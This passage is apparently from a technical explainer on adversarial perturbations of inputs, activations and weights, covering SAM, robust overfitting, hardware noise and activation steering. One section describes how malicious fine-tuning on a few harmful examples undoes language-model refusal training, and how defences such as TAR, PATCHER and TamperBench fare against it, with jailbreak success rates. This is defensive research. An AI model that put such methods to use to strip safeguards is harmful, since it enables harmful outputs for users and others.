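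SAM needs two gradient computations per update, so ordinary training got up to twice as many passes through the data in the comparison. SAM still reduced the error rate of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%, and that of a ResNet-152 on ImageNet from 20.3% to 18.4%. The benefit was much larger when 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were random. A network then reached 26.2% accuracy with ordinary training and 77.9% with SAM.

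### One perturbation for the whole batch

A single backward pass gives the gradient of the batch's average loss, so SAM's uphill step is the same for every example. Suppose two examples have gradients $(3,1)$ and $(-3,1)$. The average is $(0,1)$, and a shared step of length $\rho$ in that direction raises each loss by about $\rho$. If each example had its own step of the same length along its own gradient, each loss would rise by about $3.2\rho$.

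Computing a separate step for each example is slow, because a computer can no longer process the examples together. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* reports that this takes $2N$ forward and $2N$ backward passes for a batch of $N$ examples, compared with two of each for SAM. A faster compromise is to split the batch among several processors and have each compute its own perturbation. Foret and colleagues found that smaller groups tended to give better accuracy on new data.

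*Dynamic Reweighting* instead keeps one shared step but gives some examples more influence over its direction. It evaluates each example's loss at the current weights and at two points on opposite sides of them, then gives more influence to examples whose loss has high curvature relative to its slope. The derivation assumes that each example's loss curves only along its own gradient, which is a strong simplification. The extra evaluations add about 18% to SAM's running time.

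The paper compared these versions by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC) and whether one implies the other (RTE). The last column gives the average loss on MRPC when each example gets its own worst-case weight perturbation.

| Training | MRPC accuracy | RTE accuracy | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 67.9% | 1.93 |
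| SAM, one step per batch | 86.8% | 68.6% | 0.62 |
| SAM, reweighted batch | 87.5% | 69.3% | 0.59 |
| One step per example | 88.2% | 70.0% | 0.50 |

The per-example version used about seven times as much computation as the reweighted one and was 0.7 points more accurate on each task. Most of the fall in worst-case loss came from ordinary SAM, so in these two small tests a shared perturbation protected much more than one might expect from the example of opposing gradients.

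### Robust overfitting

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) described the problem that brought weight perturbation into adversarial training. As ordinary training continues, image classifiers usually improve on test images, or at least don't get worse. In adversarial training, accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising, but after some point accuracy on attacked test images falls. The paper called this robust overfitting. The decline is gradual, unlike the sudden collapse in catastrophic overfitting.

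On CIFAR-10, the error rate under ten-step PGD fell to a low of 43.2% soon after the first learning rate cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. On ImageNet, with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 4/255, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that performed best during training. With this change alone, the 2017 PGD method matched TRADES, which had seemed a substantial advance with its reported error rate of 43.4%. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could account for nearly all the recent gains over plain PGD training. They also tried penalties on large weights and several ways of altering the training images, but none of these did better than early stopping, though adding unlabelled images sometimes did.

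### Perturbing inputs and weights together

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* connects robust overfitting to sharpness. As the gap between training and test robustness widened, the loss also became more sensitive to small weight changes. After 200 passes through CIFAR-10, a small residual network was right on 84% of attacked training images but only 43% of attacked test images. The paper therefore adds a weight perturbation to adversarial training:

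$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\Delta_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta+\Delta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta_l$ is the weights of layer $l$ and $\Delta_l$ is their perturbation. The bound is relative to the size of each layer's weights, partly because of the rescaling problem described earlier.

Each training step first uses PGD to perturb the images. It then moves the weights uphill on the average loss over those perturbed images, computes the gradient there, subtracts the weight perturbation and applies the update. This is essentially a SAM step on adversarial examples. The method adds only about 8% to the training time, since ten PGD steps and the usual update already require eleven gradient computations, and the weight perturbation requires one more.

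The method raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy at the end of training from 44.4% to 54.7% under 20-step PGD. Most of that gain comes from avoiding robust overfitting, which early stopping could also have prevented. In runs with a smaller weight bound, peak accuracy during training rose from 52.8% to 55.4%, an improvement that early stopping can't provide.

Random weight noise didn't work as a substitute for chosen perturbations. It flattened the loss only when it was more than a hundred times as large, and noise of that size made the network hard to train. This fits the earlier result that a random direction in a high-dimensional space does far less damage than a chosen one.

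Weight perturbation raised the robust accuracy of a wide residual network against AutoAttack from 52.6% to 54.0% with PGD training, and from 53.1% to 56.2% with TRADES. With extra unlabelled images, the gain was smaller, from 59.5% to 60.1%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points. More data may therefore close some of the same gap between training and test robustness.

The 60.1% result was the best in the field in 2020, and the vision transformer described earlier has since exceeded it by about 15 points. Perturbing weights was a useful addition to adversarial training at the time, but much of the later progress came from larger datasets and more computation.

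### Compression and imprecise hardware

Rounding moves each weight by at most half the gap between the permitted values, so an engineer can ask whether any change within that limit could alter a prediction. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, derived a bound for this. If every weight in one hidden layer changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the margin between two classes changes by at most

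$$\varepsilon\,\|u\|_1\,\|z\|_1\prod_k K_k$$

Here, $u$ is the difference between the two classes' output weights, and $z$ is the input to the altered layer. For each hidden layer after the altered one, $K_k$ is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any unit in that layer.

In the first layer of the earlier example network, $u=(1,-1,1)$, the input is $(3,1)$, and no other hidden layer follows, so the bound is $\varepsilon\times3\times4=12\varepsilon$. Since the margin is 5, rounding each weight by less than 0.41 can't change the prediction. The bound is exact in this case, but in a deep network it can be far too large because the product combines worst cases that may never occur together. Tsai and colleagues also used their bounds to design a training loss.

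The problem is harder on analog chips, which can store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. This saves energy but introduces random errors that engineers can't fully remove, so they usually train the network with noise that matches the hardware. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stronger noise or SAM would work better.

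The table gives the test accuracy of ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 after Gaussian noise was added to their weights at three strengths. The noise is scaled to the largest weight in each filter. In the ramped versions, the perturbation used in training starts at zero and grows to its full size.

| Training method | Noise 0.02 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.2% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
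| Random noise, same strength as in the test | 77.6% | 70.4% | 59.4% |
| Random noise, best strength | 77.7% | 71.0% | 61.4% |
| SAM, best strength | 79.1% | 66.5% | 53.6% |
| Random noise, ramped | 78.3% | 72.4% | 65.3% |
| SAM, ramped | 79.5% | 68.1% | 60.2% |

At the two higher test strengths, training with more noise than the network would later face helped. Jacobson and colleagues explain this with a bound on the noisy loss for new data, which adds the noisy loss on the training data to a term that limits how much higher the loss on new data can be. Stronger training noise raises the first term but reduces the second. At a strength of 0.02 the benefit was negligible, and with no test noise ordinary training beat every version with random noise.

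SAM was the best choice for small errors but a poor one for large errors. A large uphill step pushes the weights towards flat regions early in training, where the gradients are so small that learning stalls before the loss gets low enough. Ramping avoids some of this, and it raised SAM's best step length from 0.3 to 1.0.

Simulations of two kinds of memory cell gave similar results. On SONOS flash, which has small errors, SAM with ramping reached 80.8%, compared with 79.3% for ordinary training. On resistive memory, which has errors about ten times as large, random noise with ramping reached 74.3%, compared with 65.6% for ordinary training. Ramping contributed little to that result, since constant noise reached 74.0%, and it made SAM slightly worse.

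All of these errors are random and spread over every weight. There is little reason to expect training with Gaussian noise to protect against a Rowhammer attack, which makes a huge change to a single weight.

### How fine-tuning undoes safety training

Safety training makes a language model more likely to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training, so anyone with the weights can use it to make harmful replies more likely again. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which ten harmful examples were enough to make a model comply. Ten examples can hardly teach a model much about a dangerous subject, but they can change how it uses what it already knows.

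A small bounded perturbation is a poor model of this attack. Fine-tuning may take hundreds of steps, and the attacker has no reason to stay within a particular distance of the original weights. Vaccine and Booster, two defences that drew on SAM, improved resistance to stronger attacks only slightly.

Tamper-resistant training therefore simulates fine-tuning itself. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. In the inner loop of their method, TAR, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model for 64 steps. The outer loop then adjusts the original weights so that the safeguard would survive the attack:

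$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{safe}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_2\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term measures how badly the safeguard fails after the attack, averaged over several kinds of simulated attacker. The second preserves the model's ordinary abilities, partly by keeping its activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

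Computing the exact gradient would require tracing how a change in $\theta$ affects all 64 of the attacker's steps. Tamirisa and colleagues avoid this by writing $\text{attack}(\theta)=\theta+\Delta$ and treating $\Delta$ as fixed. They compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones, the same shortcut used in SAM.

The choice of $L_{\text{safe}}$ mattered a great deal. When the outer loop trained the model to raise the attacker's loss, the model learned to disrupt the first few fine-tuning steps, and the attacker soon recovered. To prevent the recovery of hazardous knowledge, the outer loop instead trained the model so that, after an attack, it would be as uncertain as possible about the next token of hazardous text. This eventually held the attacker back at every step of the simulation.

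The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% on multiple-choice questions related to hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. After fine-tuning attacks, versions with other safeguards averaged between 61.3% and 66.0%, while the version with TAR averaged 35.2%. TAR also substantially reduced accuracy on unrelated questions, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

The results for refusals were much weaker. After fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR, 72.5% against the ordinary model and 84.8% against the circuit-breaker model. The circuit-breaker result shows that training that makes harmful activations unusable does not make them hard to restore.

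### Longer simulated attacks

TAR runs new simulated attacks for every update, which becomes very expensive if the attacks are long. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* proposes PATCHER, which runs one long attack, records the total change $\Delta$ in the weights and reuses it for several updates. Each update minimises

$$\alpha\,L(\theta+\Delta)+(1-\alpha)\,L(\theta)$$

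where $L$ is the loss on safe replies and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the attacked and unattacked models. The paper's analysis suggests that simulating too short an attack causes a larger error in the gradient than reusing a slightly outdated one.

The main experiments fine-tuned every weight of Qwen2.5-1.5B on three harmful datasets separately. After training on one of them, the PATCHER model complied with 18.2% of a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 56.0% for a model given only ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 91.2% for TAR. The paper's headline reductions of 53% to 68% all come from this dataset. After training on another dataset, the rate was 71.4% for PATCHER and 76.1% for the ordinary model, so the protection depends heavily on the attacker's data.

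### TamperBench

Claims about these defences are hard to compare because studies use different attacks and measures. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 open-weight models of up to about eight billion parameters against the same nine threats. Eight are forms of fine-tuning, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth perturbs embeddings while the model runs.

For every pair of model and threat, they tried 40 settings and reported the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. Without this limit, some attacks produced models that complied with harmful requests but had lost most of their ability to answer anything well. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1, and a high score requires a specific and convincing answer as well as compliance.

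For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached 0.88 and 0.93, so size alone did not protect them. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safeguards, but by less.

The 21 models included five published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, among them TAR, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. TAR gave the clearest improvement, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format.

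Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Several had been designed for weaker attackers, so the researchers also tried an attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. Against this attack, Booster with tuned settings reduced the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may be somewhat useful to a company that offers fine-tuning as a service and can limit what customers do, but they are not enough for weights that anyone can download.

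TamperBench's experiments measure refusals, so they don't directly overturn TAR's best results, which were for removing knowledge. They also don't include PATCHER, but its figures still need a similar test, because a defence can look strong until someone searches for the settings that break it.

### Prompts remain a separate threat

None of these methods necessarily stops an attacker who controls only the prompt. TAR's objective covers altered weights and a fixed collection of text, but a jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged and may use text unlike anything in that collection. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude jailbreaks from their threat model and recommend that future work defend against both jailbreaks and weight tampering. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that many input attacks work on both open and closed models, so someone who has downloaded a model can still use a jailbreak if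 that is easier than retraining it.

Protection may sometimes carry over. PATCHER also made models more resistant to jailbreak prompts, perhaps because it trains them to keep giving safe replies under a large disturbance. A developer worried about jailbreak prompts would still have to test the model against them.

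## What a perturbation of a given size means in each space

People can judge what a pixel bound means by looking at altered images, without reference to any particular network. An activation or weight bound has meaning only relative to a given network, because two networks can compute exactly the same function with activations and weights of very different sizes. A bound of 1 may therefore be large in one network and negligible in the other.

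### Rescaling the worked network

If we multiply the first-layer weights of the earlier three-unit network by 10 and divide its output weights by 10, the activation for the input $(3,1)$ changes from $(4,2,3)$ to $(40,20,30)$. The output weights become $(0.1,-0.1,0.1)$, so the margin is still $4-2+3=5$. The two networks give the same output for every input, because multiplying the input to a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

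| What changes | Distance to the boundary, original | Distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Activation | 2.89 | 28.9 |
| First-layer weights | 0.91 | 9.13 |
| Output weights | 0.93 | 0.093 |

Every input that fools one network also fools the other. But the second network looks ten times as robust as the first when judged by its activation distance, and ten times as fragile when judged by its output weights.

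Rescaling can also reverse a comparison between spaces. In the original network, the boundary is further away in activation space than in input space. Dividing the first-layer weights by 10 and multiplying the output weights by 10 cuts the activation distance to 0.289, well below the input distance. The original ranking also reverses, without rescaling, if each distance is divided by the length of the vector it changes. The shortest harmful change is 71% of the input's length and 54% of the activation's.

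Published comparisons need the same caution. *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (2023) studies networks whose first layers run on a small device and whose later layers run on a server, so an attacker might alter the activations in transit. With perturbations bounded by 0.01, all ten attacks on a ResNet-152 succeeded more often at the input than at the activations, and the paper concludes that activations are more robust. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, where adversarially trained image classifiers resisted input attacks but were highly vulnerable to small perturbations of their hidden layers.

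Both findings may be correct for the networks and measures involved, but neither establishes whether activations are generally more fragile than inputs. In the split network, a limit on the power of an interfering radio signal would give the bound on activation perturbations a physical meaning.

### Flat minima and their sharp equivalents

Flatness has the same problem, because it describes how much the loss rises within some distance of the trained weights. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that rescaling undermines three common measures of flatness.

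One measure of flatness is the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. Rescaling by every possible factor gives an endless path of equivalent networks. Each has a small region of low loss around it, and together these regions have infinite volume, so every minimum is infinitely flat by this measure.

Another measure is the curvature of the loss. Multiplying the first layer by $\alpha$ and dividing the second by $\alpha$ divides the first layer's curvatures by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies the second layer's by $\alpha^2$. Any minimum with nonzero curvature therefore has an equivalent with arbitrarily high curvature.

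The remaining measure is the largest rise in loss within a radius $\rho$, which SAM tries to limit. Suppose we shrink the first layer until the norm of its weights is at most $\rho$, and enlarge the second layer to compensate. A perturbation within the radius can then set all the first-layer weights to zero, leaving a network that gives the same output for every input. With $\rho=0.05$, dividing the worked network's first-layer weights by 45 makes them small enough for this to happen.

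Dinh and colleagues accept that the flatter minima found by ordinary training have tended to do better on new data. They argue that flatness alone can't explain this, since every flat network has sharp equivalents that make the same predictions. They could not find a way to construct such equivalents for a version of the last measure that searches only a random subspace.

*Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that rescaling can't make every sharp minimum flat, because it preserves the ratio between two curvatures in the same layer. This is true if all the weights in the layer are rescaled by the same factor. But *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) shows that each hidden unit can have its own factor, which changes the curvature ratios between units. Rescaling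 then preserves only the curvature ratios among weights entering the same unit.

Another reply is that distances stay the same under any reparameterization of the network if we change the metric along with the weights. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) credits this result to Kristiadi and colleagues. In the rescaled network, we would count 10 units of first-layer weight as 1. This is correct, but we still have to choose and state the original metric.

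### Relative and adaptive bounds

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* limits each layer's perturbation to a fraction of that layer's norm, so the limit grows or shrinks with the layer under the rescaling in the table. The shortest harmful change to the worked network's first layer is 41% of the layer's norm both before and after the rescaling.

Measuring a weight change relative to its layer's norm does not correct for the rescaling of a single unit. Multiplying only the first hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged, but it reduces the shortest harmful change from 41% to 8% of the first layer's norm, because the enlarged unit now accounts for most of that norm.

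Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, therefore scale the bound for each weight separately. They define adaptive sharpness as

$$\max_{\|T_w^{-1}\varepsilon\|\le\rho} L(w+\varepsilon)-L(w)$$

In the simplest version, $T_w$ is a diagonal matrix containing the absolute values of the weights, so the bound applies to fractional changes. If a rescaling turns the weights $w$ into $Aw$, it turns a perturbation $\varepsilon$ into $A\varepsilon$, which has the same fractional size and the same effect on the loss. Measured this way, the distance to the boundary for the worked network's output weights is 0.93 before and after either rescaling. A weight of zero could not be perturbed under this rule, so Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to each diagonal entry of $T_w$, which makes the measure slightly less invariant to rescaling.

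They then tested how well sharpness predicts the generalisation gap, which is how much higher the loss is on new data than on the training data. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. Across networks trained with different settings, the correlation was 0.17 for ordinary sharpness and 0.64 for adaptive sharpness. When only weight decay varied, it was −0.30 for ordinary sharpness and 0.53 for adaptive sharpness. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it directly changes the scale of the weights, which ordinary sharpness doesn't correct for.

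*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested adaptive sharpness, an invariant measure, in more recent settings, mostly on transformers. It found that adaptive sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation and was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data unlike the training data.

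Transformers also have symmetries that fractional bounds don't account for. In an attention head, a value matrix $W^V$ transforms information from other tokens, and an output matrix $W^O$ maps the result back to the residual stream. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) points out that replacing these matrices with $W^Vg^{-1}$ and $gW^O$, for any invertible matrix $g$, leaves the output unchanged. Because $g$ can mix coordinates as well as stretch them, the effect of a 10% change to one weight depends on which of these equivalent pairs the network uses. Bounding the change in the product $W^VW^O$ would avoid this problem for these two matrices. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a more general approach that treats all weight settings related by such symmetries as a single point.

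### How training can exploit a fixed bound

If the bound stays fixed during training, the network can lower its loss by enlarging its activations. The worst activation perturbation of length 1 reduces the margin from 5 to 3.27 in the original worked network, but only to 4.83 in the rescaled one. The logistic loss under attack falls from 0.037 to 0.008, even though both networks give the same output for every real input.

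Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, anticipated this problem. They perturbed word embeddings while training text classifiers, and noted that a model could make the perturbations insignificant by learning very large embeddings. To prevent this, they replaced each embedding $v_k$ with

$$\bar v_k=\frac{v_k-\mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}$$

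The mean and variance are computed separately for each coordinate, with more weight given to common words. Multiplying all the embeddings by 10 doesn't change the normalised embeddings.

Normalisation also makes the size of the bound easier to interpret. For film reviews, a bound of 5.0 worked well. Each embedding had 256 coordinates with a variance of 1, so a typical length was 16. The bound applied to the whole review, and reviews averaged 239 words. A perturbation of size 5.0 spread evenly over that many words would move each word's embedding by about 0.32, or 2% of its length, but an attack could concentrate it on one word and move that embedding by 31%. Xhonneux and colleagues instead give every token its own bound, so the total perturbation can grow with the length of the prompt.

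### What normalisation layers fix

Most transformers contain normalisation layers. RMSNorm, the type used in Llama models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. With every gain equal to 1, it turns both $(3,4)$ and $(30,40)$ into $(0.85,1.13)$.

However, latent adversarial training usually perturbs the residual stream before RMSNorm. Adding $(1,0)$ to $(3,4)$ gives $(4,4)$, which RMSNorm turns into $(1,1)$. Adding it to $(30,40)$ gives $(31,40)$, which becomes $(0.87,1.12)$, almost the same as without the perturbation. If the embeddings and every layer's output grow by the same factor, the model's predictions stay the same but any fixed perturbation of the stream becomes weaker, so the effect of a given bound on the perturbation depends on the stream's scale.

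Perturbing the vector after normalisation would help, though training could still enlarge the normalisation gains and shrink the next weight matrix to compensate. Weight decay may discourage this growth, and developers can check for it by comparing activation norms before and after training.

Normalisation can make bounds on weight perturbations even harder to interpret. Dinh and colleagues consider weight normalisation, which expresses a weight vector as $w=s\,v/\|v\|$ and trains $s$ and $v$ separately. The length of $v$ has no effect on the network, so rescaling $v$ can make the loss arbitrarily flat or sharp with respect to $v$.

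### How latent training sets its bounds

Researchers mostly choose the bound by trial. Sheshadri and colleagues searched over bounds in all their experiments, and chose their four evenly spaced layers by trying alternatives. Xhonneux and colleagues used a relative bound, which removes the overall scale, but they still used a fraction of 0.05 for Mistral-7B and 0.075 for Zephyr-7B, a fine-tuned version of Mistral. In seven training runs on Gemma with fractions from 0.00125 to 0.3, models trained with larger bounds were more robust but less useful.

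The theorem that Fu and Wang proved for a simplified transformer supports a relative bound. Their upper limit on the model's error contains the factor

$$\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the training bound and the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. Raising $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1 halves this factor if every singular value is 1, but reduces it by only 0.01% if every singular value is 10.

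Other recent experiments use absolute bounds. Assogba and colleagues allowed perturbations of length up to 6.0 at the embeddings and three deeper layers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses a bound of 2.0 at four depths in each of three models from different developers. The first attack was not necessarily three times as strong, because the same bound can be a different fraction of the activation in different models and layers. Within one model, the residual stream usually grows as each layer adds its output, so a fixed bound tends to be a smaller fraction of the activation in later layers.

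The search in *Trusted Model Environment* takes eight steps with a learning rate of 0.001, so the stated bound of 2.0 may not limit the attack. If each step moved every coordinate by at most 0.001, as in PGD with signed gradients, a search starting from zero could move a vector of 4,096 coordinates by no more than about 0.51. With other kinds of step, the distance would depend on the size of the gradients.

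Casper and colleagues controlled for scale more carefully when they compared layers of their text classifier, setting the bound to the same fraction of the activation norm at every layer. They found that most early layers worked fairly well and the third worked best. They clipped activations to the batch's range, which also adjusts to the network's scale. But the same range applies to all neurons, so a neuron that normally varies little can still move far outside its own range.

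Casper and colleagues also tested a distance measure that accounts for how much each neuron varies. Pixels all have similar ranges, but one neuron may vary ten times as much as another. The normalised measure multiplied each coordinate of the perturbation by that neuron's standard deviation in the batch, with a minimum value for the standard deviation so that nearly constant neurons could still be perturbed. They found no clear difference between the normalised and unnormalised measures in image classification, text classification or text generation.

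Casper and colleagues tried several bounds with each measure, which would largely cancel any difference in overall scale. The remaining difference was how the perturbation was spread across neurons, and that seems to have mattered little in these models. This result therefore doesn't show that scale is unimportant, and they still describe the perturbation size as hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

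### Pixel norms are imperfect too

Defenders of activation bounds can object that pixel norms are also poor measures of meaning. Dinh and colleagues note that shifting an image by one to four pixels can produce a large $\ell_2$ change that a person would hardly notice. In an extreme case, where the image consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, a one-pixel shift changes every pixel by the maximum amount. The scaling experiments on CIFAR-10 suggested that a small pixel change can also alter what a person sees.

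A pixel norm doesn't define which images should get the same label, but a pixel bound refers to the same set of images for every network. Preprocessing can change the numbers without changing that set. If a classifier first divides pixel values by 0.25, for example, a bound of 8/255, or about 0.031, becomes about 0.125. Activation bounds have neither this fixed reference nor an agreed link to meaning. Distances in the activations of a separate, frozen network might match human judgement better than pixel norms do, and training the network under test would not change those distances.

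### Which comparisons are legitimate

Input bounds are comparable across models if the images, the norm and the pixel scale are the same. Activation bounds are comparable between two attacks on the same layer of the same frozen network. Comparing layers or separately trained models requires a measure that removes scale, as *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* (2026) does by using ratios of distances between hidden states. Perturbations of equal size by such a measure can still do very different amounts of damage at different layers.

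Bounds from different spaces must be converted to the same space before they can be compared. In the worked network, the chain-rule bound converted the activation distance into an input distance of at least 1.67. After the rescaling, the bound is $28.9/17.3$, which is still 1.67.

*Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (Shor, Fetaya and colleagues, 2025) uses a conversion of this kind. It studies classifiers that receive each image as the parameters of a small network that reproduces it. Shor and colleagues found it difficult to define a direct bound on those parameters. One of their attacks changes the parameters, measures how far the reproduced image moves, and adjusts the perturbation until the image is within the permitted range. An ordinary classifier's weights don't encode a particular image, so the closest equivalent is how far a weight change moves the decision boundary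 near each image. That distance varies from image to image.

Researchers can compare training methods without matching their bounds by comparing the best trade-offs each method achieves, as Casper and colleagues did. The bound is then a setting to tune for each method, like the learning rate. Giving two methods the same numerical bound in different spaces, or tuning the bound for only one, would make the comparison unfair.

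## Whether a perturbed activation corresponds to any real input

An activation is reachable if some real input produces it in the unmodified network. Latent adversarial training and activation steering both move activations to points that may not be reachable. If attackers control only the input, a failure at an unreachable activation can't harm anyone. A search that includes unreachable activations may still be useful, but only if the failures it finds are related to ones that real inputs can cause.

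### The reachable surface in the worked network

In the three-unit network used earlier, the hidden units compute $x_1+x_2$, $x_1-x_2$ and $x_1$, each followed by a ReLU. As long as all three units are on, every activation satisfies

$$h_1+h_2=2h_3$$

because both sides equal $2x_1$. Two inputs feed three hidden units, so the reachable activations form a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional space. The surface bends where a unit switches off, but near the input $(3,1)$, whose activation is $(4,2,3)$, it is a flat plane.

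The smallest activation change that reaches the decision boundary has length 2.89 and leads to $(2.33,3.67,1.33)$. There, $h_1+h_2$ is 6 but $2h_3$ is only 2.67, so the point is off the surface. To find the smallest change that stays on the surface, we remove the part of the margin's gradient perpendicular to the plane. This turns the gradient from $(1,-1,1)$ into $(1.33,-0.67,0.33)$, which has length 1.53. The starting margin is 5, so this change has length $5/1.53=3.27$. It leads to $(1.14,3.43,2.29)$, which the input $(2.29,-1.14)$ produces.

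An activation search with a bound of 3 would therefore report a failure that no input can cause. The reachable activations near a harmful one may also be harmless. The reachable activation closest to $(2.33,3.67,1.33)$ is $(1.78,3.11,2.44)$, which is 1.36 away, and the network still classifies it correctly with a margin of 1.11.

### Why a steered activation matches no prompt

Images can vary almost continuously, so their activations can fill a surface. But a language model with a limited context accepts only finitely many prompts, so their activations are isolated points. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that activation steering almost surely moves a model's activations to a point that no prompt produces.

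Their proof extends a result by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. A function is injective if it never maps two inputs to the same output. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the activation at the last token of prompt $s$, and consider the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the parameters:

$$D(\theta)=\|r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\|^2$$

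If the model's components are smooth enough, $D$ is real-analytic, which means that it equals its Taylor series near every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, $\theta_1^2-\theta_2$ is zero on a curve, which has no area. So to show that $D$ is zero only on a set with no volume, it is enough to find one setting of the parameters at which the two prompts have different activations. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by hand, and conclude that a model with random initial weights almost surely gives the two prompts different activations. They also prove that finitely many steps of gradient descent preserve this property, because the steps can't map a region with volume into a set with no volume.

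They then compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no identical pair in any model. In Llama-3.1-8B the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. Storing the weights of several models in four or eight bits produced no matches either.

Mishra and colleagues apply the same argument to the distance between a prompt's activation and a steered one:

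$$G(\theta)=\|r(s';\theta)-\tilde r(s;\theta)-v(\theta)\|^2$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector and $\tilde r$ is the activation just before the vector is added. For a random $v$ the result is almost obvious, since a random shift has zero probability of landing exactly on one of finitely many points. In practice, people usually compute $v$ from the model itself, as the average activation over prompts that show some behaviour minus the average over prompts that don't. Such a $v$ is also a real-analytic function of the parameters, so $G$ is too. Mishra et al. construct parameters for which $G$ isn't zero, so $G$ is not identically zero and each prompt has zero probability of matching. Since there are finitely many prompts, the probability that any of them matches is also zero.

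Setting $v$ to the exact difference between two prompts' activations makes the steered activation of one prompt match the activation of the other. The paper proves that the two almost surely stop matching at the next token.

### What the proof assumes

"Almost surely" refers to the random draw of the initial weights. The proof needs smooth activation functions such as GELU, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks. It also treats activations as exact real numbers, although computers round them. Mishra and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover quantization, though they got similar experimental results with a four-bit version of a Llama model.

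The argument also assumes that no position has the same token in every prompt used to compute the vector. Chat models normally break this assumption because every prompt is wrapped in the same template. The argument can probably be repaired, because a template shared by both sets of prompts would largely cancel when one set's average is subtracted from the other's.

The gap comes from the tokens, not from the layers that process them. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that if an attacker can choose any embeddings, the transformer blocks used in most current language models can produce every activation. Each block normalises its input, computes a bounded change from it and adds this change to the input. In one dimension, $x$ plus a continuous quantity between −2 and 2 is below any given target when $x$ is low enough and above it when $x$ is high enough,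 so it equals the target somewhere in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to many dimensions.

Every perturbed activation at a deep layer therefore corresponds to some sequence of embeddings, though perhaps one far from the original. Jiang and Haghtalab used this property to make GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published years after the model was trained. They note that their theorems don't apply directly to attacks that use real tokens. In plain two-layer ReLU networks, a perturbed activation need not correspond to any input, as the worked network illustrates.

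### Tests on three small models

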